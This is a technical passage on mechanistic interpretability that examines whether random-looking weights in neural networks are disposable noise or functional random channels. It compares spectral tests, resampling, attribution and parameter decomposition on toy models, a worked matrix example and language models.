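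Each of the first N terms has rank one, so it can serve as a subcomponent. When feature i is absent, fᵢᵀx is zero, so its term outputs zero and its mask can take any value. When the feature is present, the term outputs Rfᵢ, the only information about the feature that reaches later layers. If those layers use it, the term's causal importance should be 1 when the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The last term outputs zero on every input, so it can go into the delta component.

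Every output vector Rfᵢ is still a list of random numbers and would look random in the singular-vector tests described earlier. Parameter decomposition can detect the channel because the network needs each term exactly when one particular feature is present. If no later layer used the output of R, every causal importance would be 0, so the method distinguishes two cases that a spectral test cannot.

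In the earlier example of a frozen layer whose data reach 200 directions, parameter decomposition splits the weights into 200 subcomponents and a remainder that can be removed. An input with 20 features needs only 20 of the subcomponents.

The adversary can't damage this decomposition either. The later layers still have to handle interference between the features that are present, but those terms have a causal importance of 1 and stay on. The other terms output exactly zero whatever their masks are.

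A toy experiment in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* has the same form but uses trained weights. A small network compresses five features into two dimensions with a 2 × 5 matrix and then reconstructs them. Each feature has its own input, so the feature directions are orthonormal. The method found five subcomponents, although the matrix has rank two. Each had almost exactly the same direction as one column of the matrix, and their lengths agreed to within 1%. The method also recovered all 40 columns in a network that compresses 40 features into ten dimensions.

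### Dense and overlapping features

The number of subcomponents this saves depends on how sparse the features are. If each of 1,000 orthonormal features is present with probability p, an average input needs 1,000p subcomponents, which is 20 for p = 0.02 but 500 for p = 0.5. If every feature is always present, the network needs all 1,000 subcomponents on every input, and any other set of 1,000 that adds up to R does equally well. The method should still find that the network depends on the channel, but the parts it returns needn't correspond to features.

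Overlap is harmless as long as the features are linearly independent, so that no feature is a combination of the others. One can then replace the input vector fᵢ with a vector vᵢ whose dot product is 1 with feature i and 0 with every other feature. However, vᵢ has to be longer than fᵢ, so it amplifies anything else in the activation. In 1,000 dimensions, vᵢ is about 1.05 times as long as fᵢ for 100 random directions and about 3.2 times as long for 900.

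With more features than dimensions, no such vectors exist. Take five features spaced evenly around a circle in two dimensions, and let R be the identity matrix, which passes them on unchanged. For these directions

f₁f₁ᵀ + … + f₅f₅ᵀ = 2.5 I.

The five parts add up to I only if we multiply each by 0.4. Feature i's own part then supplies only 40% of the feature's output, and other features' parts supply the rest. Making each part full-sized doesn't help, because the output is then 2.5 times as large as it should be when all five are switched on. With 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, a feature's own part would supply only about a tenth of its output.

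*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* tested this case by inserting an identity matrix in the middle of the network with five features in two dimensions. The method split the identity into two parts rather than one per feature. It should likewise decompose a random channel with more features than input dimensions into a block of parts that the network needs on almost every input.

Christensen and Smith found an intermediate case in a two-layer transformer that copies a token from earlier in a sequence. One value matrix has to carry the identity of any of 128 tokens. Parameter decomposition split it into 11 subcomponents, with about five active at a time, although only one token needs copying. They think keeping 128 tokens distinguishable requires more than one dimension.

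### Toy models with random embeddings

The compressed computation model from the section on resampling comes closer to a random channel because it contains a fixed random embedding. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* split the input matrix of the model's 50 neurons into 100 subcomponents, one per feature. It kept the output matrix as a single block of 50 subcomponents that the network needs together.

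Critics have asked whether such a model is a fair test. They point out that the 100 input directions are easy to separate because they are linearly independent in 1,000 dimensions. The output matrix is more interesting because 100 features have to share 50 neurons, and there the method returned the whole matrix. The fixed embedding also prevents training from arranging how the features interfere, which it could do in an ordinary network.

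The method's developers replied that random directions do overlap, and that the features interfere again inside the 50 neurons. They think the method is right to leave the output matrix undivided, because a separate readout for every feature would add a lot of noise. But they agreed that the model was a worse test than they had hoped, because its low loss turned out to depend on the mixing matrix that the random embedding creates.

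The critics seem right about the input side, where the calculation above gives input vectors only 5% longer than the features. They also expected parts in superposition to add up to more than the original weights, and the example with five features shows that this can happen in a layer that only passes features on. The developers answer that when a matrix contains separate computations, the weights for those computations add up to the matrix, even if they interfere.

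Both results are still correct for deciding what to delete, because the network needs the output matrix whether or not the method can divide it. A more serious gap is that the decomposition covered only the two trained matrices around the neurons and left out the embedding, which is the random matrix in this model. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the method can decompose a random channel.

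When the penalty on causal importance was too strong, the output matrix split into roughly 100 parts with low causal importance, and the reconstruction got worse. Bushnaq and colleagues later traced most of this spurious splitting to an implementation detail that let masks fall slightly below zero.

### Where the disposable noise goes

In principle, noise that nothing uses belongs in the delta component. The delta component's causal importance is 0 on every input, and both the random masks and the adversary can remove any fraction of it. If it contains something the network needs, removing it raises the reconstruction loss, and training moves that part into a subcomponent.

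But the method also penalizes the size of the delta component. Bushnaq and colleagues added this penalty because the delta component might otherwise hide a complicated computation, since it can have any rank and their reconstruction losses are imperfect. At the end of training, the mean squared entry of the delta component was 0.0000024. With its coefficient of 10 million, the penalty contributed 24.0 of the total loss of 24.62.

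Much of the disposable noise is therefore likely to end up elsewhere. It can go into subcomponents with a causal importance of 0, which carry no penalty. It can also become part of subcomponents that the network needs, because replacing an input vector fᵢ with fᵢ + z doesn't change the output on any input if z is perpendicular to the reached subspace.

This effect could be large in the frozen layer. If the decomposition has only 200 subcomponents, the delta component is smallest when each input vector is fᵢ plus a random vector of about the same length, which puts the input vector about 45 degrees away from fᵢ. Projecting the input vectors onto the reached subspace removes this noise without changing any output, so anyone interpreting the subcomponents should do this first.

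### Decomposing a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues split the 24 attention and feed-forward matrices of their 67-million-parameter model into 38,912 subcomponents. At the end, 9,972 of these were alive, meaning their average causal importance was above one millionth. The network needed about 205 of them, to some degree, at each position in a text.

| Layer | Alive subcomponents | Needed per position |
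|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 2 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 3 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 4 | 3,472 | 92.0 |

The 24 matrices have 18,432 singular components in total, but only 9,972 subcomponents are alive. Each subcomponent has rank one, so the alive ones have a combined rank of at most 9,972. If the matrices have full rank, the remaining weights must have a combined rank of at least 8,460. Nearly half of the directions in these matrices, counted by rank, may therefore belong to parts that the network almost never needs, though those parts may account for only a small share of the squared weights. The second layer's query matrix has 768 singular components but only 15 alive subcomponents.

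Adding subcomponents did not increase the number that were alive, meaning active at least once per million tokens. Separate runs with half to four times as many subcomponents each had between 6,500 and 7,000 alive. If the method were picking up arbitrary noise as function, one would expect more alive subcomponents in the larger runs.

A dead subcomponent isn't always safe to remove. If the network fully needs a subcomponent at one position in two million, its average causal importance is 0.0000005, so it counts as dead. The training loss also allows parts with small effects to be dropped. Fully keeping a subcomponent that the network needs at one position in 1,000 adds about 0.0007 to the loss at each of those positions, and fully keeping one everywhere adds about 0.0017. If removing a part changes the KL divergence by much less than this, training is unlikely to keep it.

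The average loss under different masks shows how much function the discarded parts contain.

| What stays switched on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, no delta component | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks, no delta component | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

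The last column gives the point in the original training run at which the network first reached the same loss. Removing the delta component raises the loss by only about 0.01, but this is equivalent to undoing the last 17.6% of training because the loss changes very slowly near the end. Judged by average loss, the delta component is therefore nearly disposable, though it probably still contributes a little to what the network does.

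This result is weaker evidence about noise in general, because the 28,940 dead subcomponents were still switched on and could contain removable noise. A more direct test would remove the dead subcomponents together with the delta component and keep everything else at full strength. Comparing the removed weights with the Marchenko–Pastur law would then show whether they look random.

The decomposition also left out the embedding and unembedding, which hold more than half of the model's parameters, so it gives no evidence about random-looking weights in those matrices. In other models, however, Xu found that the smallest singular directions of the unembedding matter a great deal.

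### When the adversary exploits interference

Bushnaq and colleagues also let the adversary search for the most damaging masks. It could reduce each subcomponent only in proportion to how unimportant that subcomponent was supposed to be, and it could reduce the delta component as well.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
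| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A network that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a KL divergence of at most log 50,277 ≈ 10.8. At 160 steps, the masked network does much worse than that because it gives very low probability to tokens that the original network makes likely. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts clearly have large effects.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every possible mask. Suppose 10,000 unused parts each add either 0.001 or −0.001 to a readout, with random signs. Together they typically shift it by about 0.1, which later layers can ignore. But an adversarially chosen mask that keeps the roughly 5,000 positive parts and removes the negative ones shifts it by about 5. Every part then appears to matter, although the network uses none of them.

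To limit this, they make the adversary use the same r's for every text in an evaluation batch. If the signs are independent from one text to the next, a choice of r's that raises the readout on one text mostly fails to raise it on the others. The largest average push then shrinks with the square root of the number of texts, from 5 for one text to about 0.4 for 100 and 0.04 for 10,000. The adversary can still expose a real flaw in the decomposition, because such a flaw affects many inputs in the same way.

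During training, each place in the batch has its own r's, which carry over from one batch to the next while the texts change. Sharing one set of r's across the whole dataset would take too much computation. The adversary gets three updates per batch, so it has little time to adapt to any single text.

The figures in the table come from r's shared across 128 texts, so interference specific to single texts is unlikely to explain the whole collapse. Interference that repeats across texts could contribute more. If the activations have a large mean, an unused part whose input vector overlaps with that mean outputs nearly the same thing on every text. In the example with 10,000 parts, the signs would then stay the same across texts, and a shared mask could again produce the full shift of 5. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much better robustness is possible, and they want stronger adversaries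 to train against.

They have not settled how much robustness is enough. They suggest considering which ablations someone would actually perform, and on which inputs. Compression is relatively easy because it applies one fixed mask to all inputs, so the tester can measure the damage directly. Explaining the network is harder because explanations of different inputs keep different parts, and combining those explanations only works if the extra parts don't interfere.

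### Interference weights

Interference also makes it hard to read a network's weights feature by feature. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study this in networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. If W is the compression matrix, the effective weight from feature j to feature i is entry (i, j) of WᵀW. Many of these entries are nonzero only because the features have to share dimensions. Olah and colleagues call them interference weights.

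Interference can be defined in two ways. The first definition is the difference between an effective weight and its ideal value, which is the value it would have if the features did not have to share dimensions. Under the second, an effective weight is interference if setting it to zero doesn't raise the loss. Both definitions take a lot of compute to apply to large models, because the number of effective weights grows with the square of the number of features.

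Small size is not a reliable sign of interference. In a more complicated toy network with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the real weights and the interference weights overlapped in size. Olah and colleagues tried scores that take less compute, such as a weight's average attribution or how often it has an effect. These scores looked more promising when judged by how much useful weight they keep than by how many real weights they find. Olah and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and ask readers to treat all of it with low confidence.

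Olah and colleagues also question whether the weights of separate computations always sum to the network's weights. If two features point in opposite directions along a single dimension, one weight of 2 doubles both. Two separate parts of size 2 would add up to 4, so a decomposition has to treat the weight as one shared part. They think partial sharing of this kind may be common, which would be a problem for any method that writes the weights as a sum.

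Comparing networks trained from different random seeds can also help distinguish real weights from noise. In the toy networks, the real weights agreed between two seeds, while the interference weights were mostly unrelated. But comparing the raw entries of a random channel would wrongly suggest that the channel is pure noise, because two independent draws R and R′ are unrelated.

The effective weights RᵀR give a different result because their diagonal is near 1 for every draw and only the small off-diagonal entries are unrelated from one draw to the next. The comparison can therefore reveal a random channel, but only if the tester already knows the features and how later layers read them.

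Knowing which effective weights are interference doesn't make it possible to delete them, because they come from the same entries of R as the signal. A channel with 10,000 features and 1,000 outputs has 100 million effective weights but only 10 million actual ones. Removing all the interference would require making 10,000 columns perpendicular to one another in 1,000 dimensions, which is impossible.

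## Running all the tests on one matrix with known contents

Nobody knows in advance which random-looking weights in a trained network matter, so it is hard to check whether a test gave the right answer. We can check this on a matrix we build ourselves, because we know what we put in it. The example below is a calculation, not a published experiment, and its figures are the values expected for large matrices.

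### The matrix and the layer that reads it

Let

W = R + 3u₁v₁ᵀ + 0.8u₂v₂ᵀ,

where R is a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of independent normal entries with variance 1/1,000. The other two terms are learned signals, one strong and one weak.

The activations lie in a random 100-dimensional subspace. Each of 100 features has its own direction in this subspace, and these directions, f₁, …, f₁₀₀, have length one and are perpendicular to each other. Each feature is present on a tenth of the inputs, independently of the others, and when present its value is 1 or −1 equally often. The strong signal reads feature 1 (v₁ = f₁), and the weak signal reads feature 2 (v₂ = f₂). The signals' output directions, u₁ and u₂, are random and perpendicular to each other.

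The next layer computes 102 readouts. It measures the output along u₁, along u₂, and, for each feature i, along Rfᵢ, the random vector that R produces for that feature. A feature that is present gives a readout of 1 through its random vector, 3 through the strong signal and 0.8 through the weak one. With ten features present, interference has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so even the weak signal's readout is about eight times that.

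If P keeps the part of an activation that lies in the reached subspace, then RP is a random channel and R(I − P) is unused randomness, even though both come from the same random draw of R.

| Content | Share of squared weights | Share of output energy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong signal | 0.9% | 8.2% |
| Weak signal | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| Random channel | 9.9% | 91.2% |
| Unused randomness | 89.1% | 0% |

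### The spectrum, with and without the activations

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, worked out where a learned signal appears in a random spectrum. Suppose the shorter side of the matrix is c times the longer one, and the entries have a variance of one over the longer side. A signal of strength θ then produces an outlier at

√((1 + θ²)(c + θ²)) / θ

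if θ is greater than c^(1/4), and no outlier otherwise. W is square, so c = 1 and the strong signal appears at 3.33. The weak signal is below the threshold, so the other 999 singular values look like an ordinary bulk ending at 2. Someone who deleted the bulk as noise would lose the weak signal and the random channel.

Using the activations makes the spectrum more sensitive. Let F be the 1,000 × 100 matrix with columns f₁ to f₁₀₀, so WF describes only what W does to the reached directions. Any other perpendicular basis of the subspace gives the same singular values, so the tester doesn't need to know the features. For WF, c = 0.1, the bulk runs from 0.68 to 1.32, and the threshold falls to 0.56. The strong signal appears at 3.18 and the weak one at 1.38, because the 900 unreached directions no longer add noise.

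Random fluctuations of a few hundredths could hide the weak outlier in some draws, and so could a poor noise estimate. The standard deviation of all the entries of WF includes the strong signal, which raises the estimated edge from 1.32 to 1.38, right where the weak outlier is. Removing the strong outlier before estimating the noise avoids this. The other 98 singular values still look like pure noise, although they account for most of the output.

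### Removing parts of the matrix

The damage from removing W's own bulk singular components follows their energy, as in the random baseline. Each bulk input vector has about 0.1 of its squared length in the reached subspace, give or take 0.01. The outlier carries 9% of the output energy, the next 100 components 29%, and the smallest 500 components 10%.

Removing the outlier component cuts the strong readout from 3 to about 0.04, so it closely matches one of the matrix's known contents, which no other component does. Removing the 500 smallest components lowers every random-channel readout from 1 to about 0.89. No large group of components can be removed without lowering the readouts, even though 89% of the squared weight serves no function.

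Splitting the matrix by its inputs shows that the W(I − P) part is unused. Removing it leaves every output unchanged, while removing WP sets every output to zero. WP has rank 100, so it can be stored exactly with 200,000 numbers instead of a million.

To check whether the bulk of WF is noise, we keep its two outliers and remove the other 98 components. The layer loses 89% of its output energy, and the readouts of features 3 to 100 fall from 1 to almost 0. Removing the components that a spectral test would classify as noise reveals the random channel, but only along directions that the data reach.

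### Resampling and refitting

Replacing W(I − P) with a fresh random draw changes nothing. Replacing WP with a fresh draw of variance 1/1,000 makes all 102 readouts useless, because they are about 0 ± 0.1 whether or not a feature is present. The expected squared error is 21, compared with 11 for removing WP. This ratio is close to the factor of two derived earlier.

Refitting the next layer by least squares repairs all the readouts exactly, so this test can't distinguish the two learned signals from the random channel. If we zero WP instead, refitting can't recover anything.

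A refit that allows only a rotation does separate them. Readouts of features 3 to 100 return to within a few percent of 1. But the strong readout reaches only about 0.94 instead of 3, and the weak one about 0.62 instead of 0.8, because a rotation can't restore the extra length that training added.

The closest published experiment is the rainbow network of Guth and colleagues, although its fresh draws also preserved the learned covariances.

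### Attribution and masking

Squaring the per-input attributions and then averaging them gives 0.1 for each feature's part of the random channel, 0.9 for the strong signal, 0.064 for the weak one and 0 for the unused randomness. Attribution is exact for linear readouts, but the random channel's scores could fall close to zero if the next layer saturated.

The masking test splits W into 100 rank-one parts, Wfᵢfᵢᵀ, with W(I − P) as the delta component. An average input needs ten of these parts, and the other 90 output zero whatever their masks are. If W were split into its singular components instead, random masks would weaken every readout on every input.

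There are only 100 parts because the strong signal and R both respond to feature 1, and their sum, (Rf₁ + 3u₁)f₁ᵀ, still has rank one. Masking shows that the network needs this part, but not how much of it training added. The lengths of the output vectors help us estimate that. A random output vector has length 1.00 ± 0.02, while the vectors for features 1 and 2 have lengths 3.16 and 1.28. The weak signal was barely above the edge in the spectrum of WF, but once we know the feature directions, the length of its output vector is about 12 standard deviations above the random value.

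The table collects the results. "False" marks a wrong conclusion that a tester could easily draw.

| Test | Strong signal | Weak signal | Random channel | Unused randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum of W | Outlier at 3.33 | False: looks like noise | False: looks like noise | Looks like noise |
| Spectrum of WF | Outlier at 3.18 | Outlier at 1.38, easily missed | False: looks like noise | Left out |
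| Removing singular components of W | Found | Not isolated | Damage spread over all components | False: looks needed |
| Removing WP or W(I − P) | Needed | Needed | Needed | Disposable |
| Removing the bulk of WF | Kept | Kept | Needed | Left out |
| Resampling, next layer fixed | Needed | Needed | Needed; false if taken as learned | Disposable |
| Resampling, rotation refit | Not repaired | Partly repaired | Repaired | No change |
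| Squared attribution | 0.9 | 0.064 | 0.1 per feature; false zero if the next layer saturates | 0 |
| Joint masking | Needed, merged with the channel | Needed, merged with the channel | Needed when its feature is present | Delta component |

### An order of work

It makes sense to start with the cheapest tests and use each result to narrow the next test.

1. Compute the spectrum of each matrix. This takes one singular value decomposition and no data. Use it to find strong learned signals, and don't delete anything yet.
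2. Run the network on a large set of inputs and compute C, the uncentred second moment of the activations. Find the directions with almost no activation, then repeat the spectral test on the rest. A backward pass on the same inputs gives per-input attributions at little extra cost.
3. Remove the weights on the nearly unreached directions. Then remove the bulk on the reached directions, all at once and in groups, and measure the damage on new inputs.
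4. If the bulk matters, resample it with several draws. Test each draw with the next layer fixed, after a rotation and after a least-squares refit.
5. Use joint masking if you need to know which parts the network needs on which inputs.

The first three steps are usually enough for compressing a model, because the ablation directly measures the effect of the planned cut. The last two are needed to explain the network, since a random channel and a learned pattern have different explanations.

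Masking comes last partly because it takes a lot of compute and may not yet work well in large models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, trained each decomposition of a single weight matrix on 2 billion tokens. To test the parts, they showed a language model four texts on which a part was active and one text from another part, and asked it to find the odd one out. On a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, the parts from adversarial parameter decomposition scored 0.20, no better than chance.

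Cao and colleagues' own method scored 0.62. It learns a sparse set of activation features, each of which switches one rank-one weight part on or off. It trains the parts to reproduce the matrix's own output instead of the network's final output. This gives a more direct training signal in a deep model, but it doesn't show whether later layers use the matrix's output, which is the evidence we need here. In the constructed example, the method would have to reproduce the output of R even if no later layer read it. Cao and colleagues also drop the ablation losses, after finding mixed or negative effects. Anyone who uses their parts to decide what to delete should therefore ablate those parts in the full network.

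### Controls and reporting

A tester can insert a random channel into a real network without changing its outputs. For a weight matrix W with 1,000 inputs, the tester draws a 4,000 × 1,000 random matrix R₀ with entry variance 1/4,000 and replaces W with two linear layers, first R₀ and then WR₀⁺, where R₀⁺ is the pseudoinverse of R₀. Since R₀⁺R₀ = I, the two layers compute the same function as W.

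R₀ looks random by every spectral test, but without it the new layers output nothing. A procedure that classifies R₀ as removable noise therefore fails this positive control. R₀'s extra rows keep its singular values between about 0.5 and 1.5. A square random matrix of this width would have a smallest singular value near 0.001, and inverting it would greatly amplify rounding errors. The toy networks in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* serve a similar purpose, since their contents are also known in advance.

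For the negative control, the tester plants noise that the network can't use:

1. Append 100 zeros to every activation x that enters W.
2. Append 100 columns of random weights, N, to W.
3. Multiply the longer activation by a random orthogonal matrix Q, and the wider weight matrix by Qᵀ on the right.

The output is still Wx, but the planted weights are no longer in separate columns. A good procedure should find the 100 empty directions and remove the weights that act on them. A procedure that labels these weights necessary would also mislabel real noise.

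It also helps to compare a result with what chance would produce. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same method on B randomized networks and calculating

p = (1 + number of random results at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1).

With 99 randomized networks, the smallest possible p is 0.01. Whether the test detects a random channel depends heavily on the statistic. If the statistic uses only the singular values of R, p is equally likely to be anything from 0.01 to 1, because R is itself a random draw. If the statistic is the average readout of the features that are present, R scores about 1, fresh draws score about 0, and p is 0.01. To isolate one matrix this way, the tester should randomize only that matrix and keep the next layer fixed.

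A report of the results should give:

- the inputs, how many there were, and whether they included rare cases
- the output measure and the tolerance
- what replaced each removed part, and whether later layers could adjust
- the average and the worst damage, with the spread over random draws
- the results of both planted controls

In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) say that how to choose the tolerance is still an open problem. They suggest making it about as large as the variation between networks trained on the same task from different seeds, if several such networks are available.

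### How real networks differ from the example

The most important difference is that real activations rarely leave a subspace exactly empty. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues replace the exact condition with an approximate one. If the activations along a direction have typical size s, the weights that multiply them can change by about √ε/s before the loss rises by more than about ε. With s = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, these weights can change by about 10, so their current values hardly matter.

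Small activations along many directions can add up. Suppose the 900 unreached directions in the example each had a tenth of the typical activation of a reached direction. Removing their weights would then reduce the output energy by about 8%. At a third of the typical activation, the 900 directions together would carry as much output energy as the random channel. The tester therefore has to check the group's total as well as each direction.

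*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) measures how widely activations spread across dimensions in several language models. Its measure is the effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the centred activations' singular values, scaled to sum to 1. The effective rank was about 60% of the available dimensions for attention outputs and about 90% for the residual stream and feed-forward outputs.

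In the variant where 900 directions have a tenth of the typical activation, the effective rank is 57%, although the other 100 directions hold 92% of the variance. An effective rank of 60% therefore doesn't mean that 60% of the directions matter or that the other 40% are empty.

Wang and colleagues also measured how many dimensions the model needs. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the top 39.1% of the attention output's dimensions recovered over 99% of the loss caused by deleting that output. For the residual stream, the same recovery required 96.9% of dimensions. The query, key and value matrices read from the residual stream, so there is probably little to remove on their input side. There is more to remove on the output side of the attention-output matrix, where many directions contribute little.

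They collected 10 million activation vectors for each estimate, so a feature present at one position in a million would appear in about ten of them. They also subtracted the mean and excluded unusually long activations. Both steps can hide directions that the network uses, so someone looking for removable weights should skip them.

Weight decay can also make unchanged random weights look like outliers, as in the earlier rectangular example. If weight decay had shrunk R(I − P) to zero, the remaining singular values of W would all be at least about 0.68. Estimating the noise from all the entries would put the upper edge of the bulk at 0.66, so the whole random channel would count as outliers.

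Training can also make a weak signal easier to see than in the example. The detection threshold assumes that the signal's directions are unrelated to the random matrix, but gradients depend on the current weights. If training added 0.8 to the strength of one of R's own singular components, raising its singular value from 1.5 to 2.3, that component would stand out clearly. More generally, Berlyand and colleagues describe the split into randomness and a low-rank signal as a modelling device, not a claim about trained networks.

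Finally, later layers in a real network may respond to only some of what reaches them. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) multiplies the derivatives of successive layers in Llama 3.1 8B to estimate how a small change at the start affects the result at the end. The product has an effective rank of 6.7, so the paper concludes that only about seven of 4,096 input directions still affect the result.

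That conclusion seems too strong as a guide to deletion. This version of effective rank uses squared singular values, so a direction amplified a hundredth as much as the strongest one counts only a ten-thousandth as much. A large activation along that direction could still change the prediction. So a tester who uses derivatives to choose which output directions to remove still has to run the ablation.
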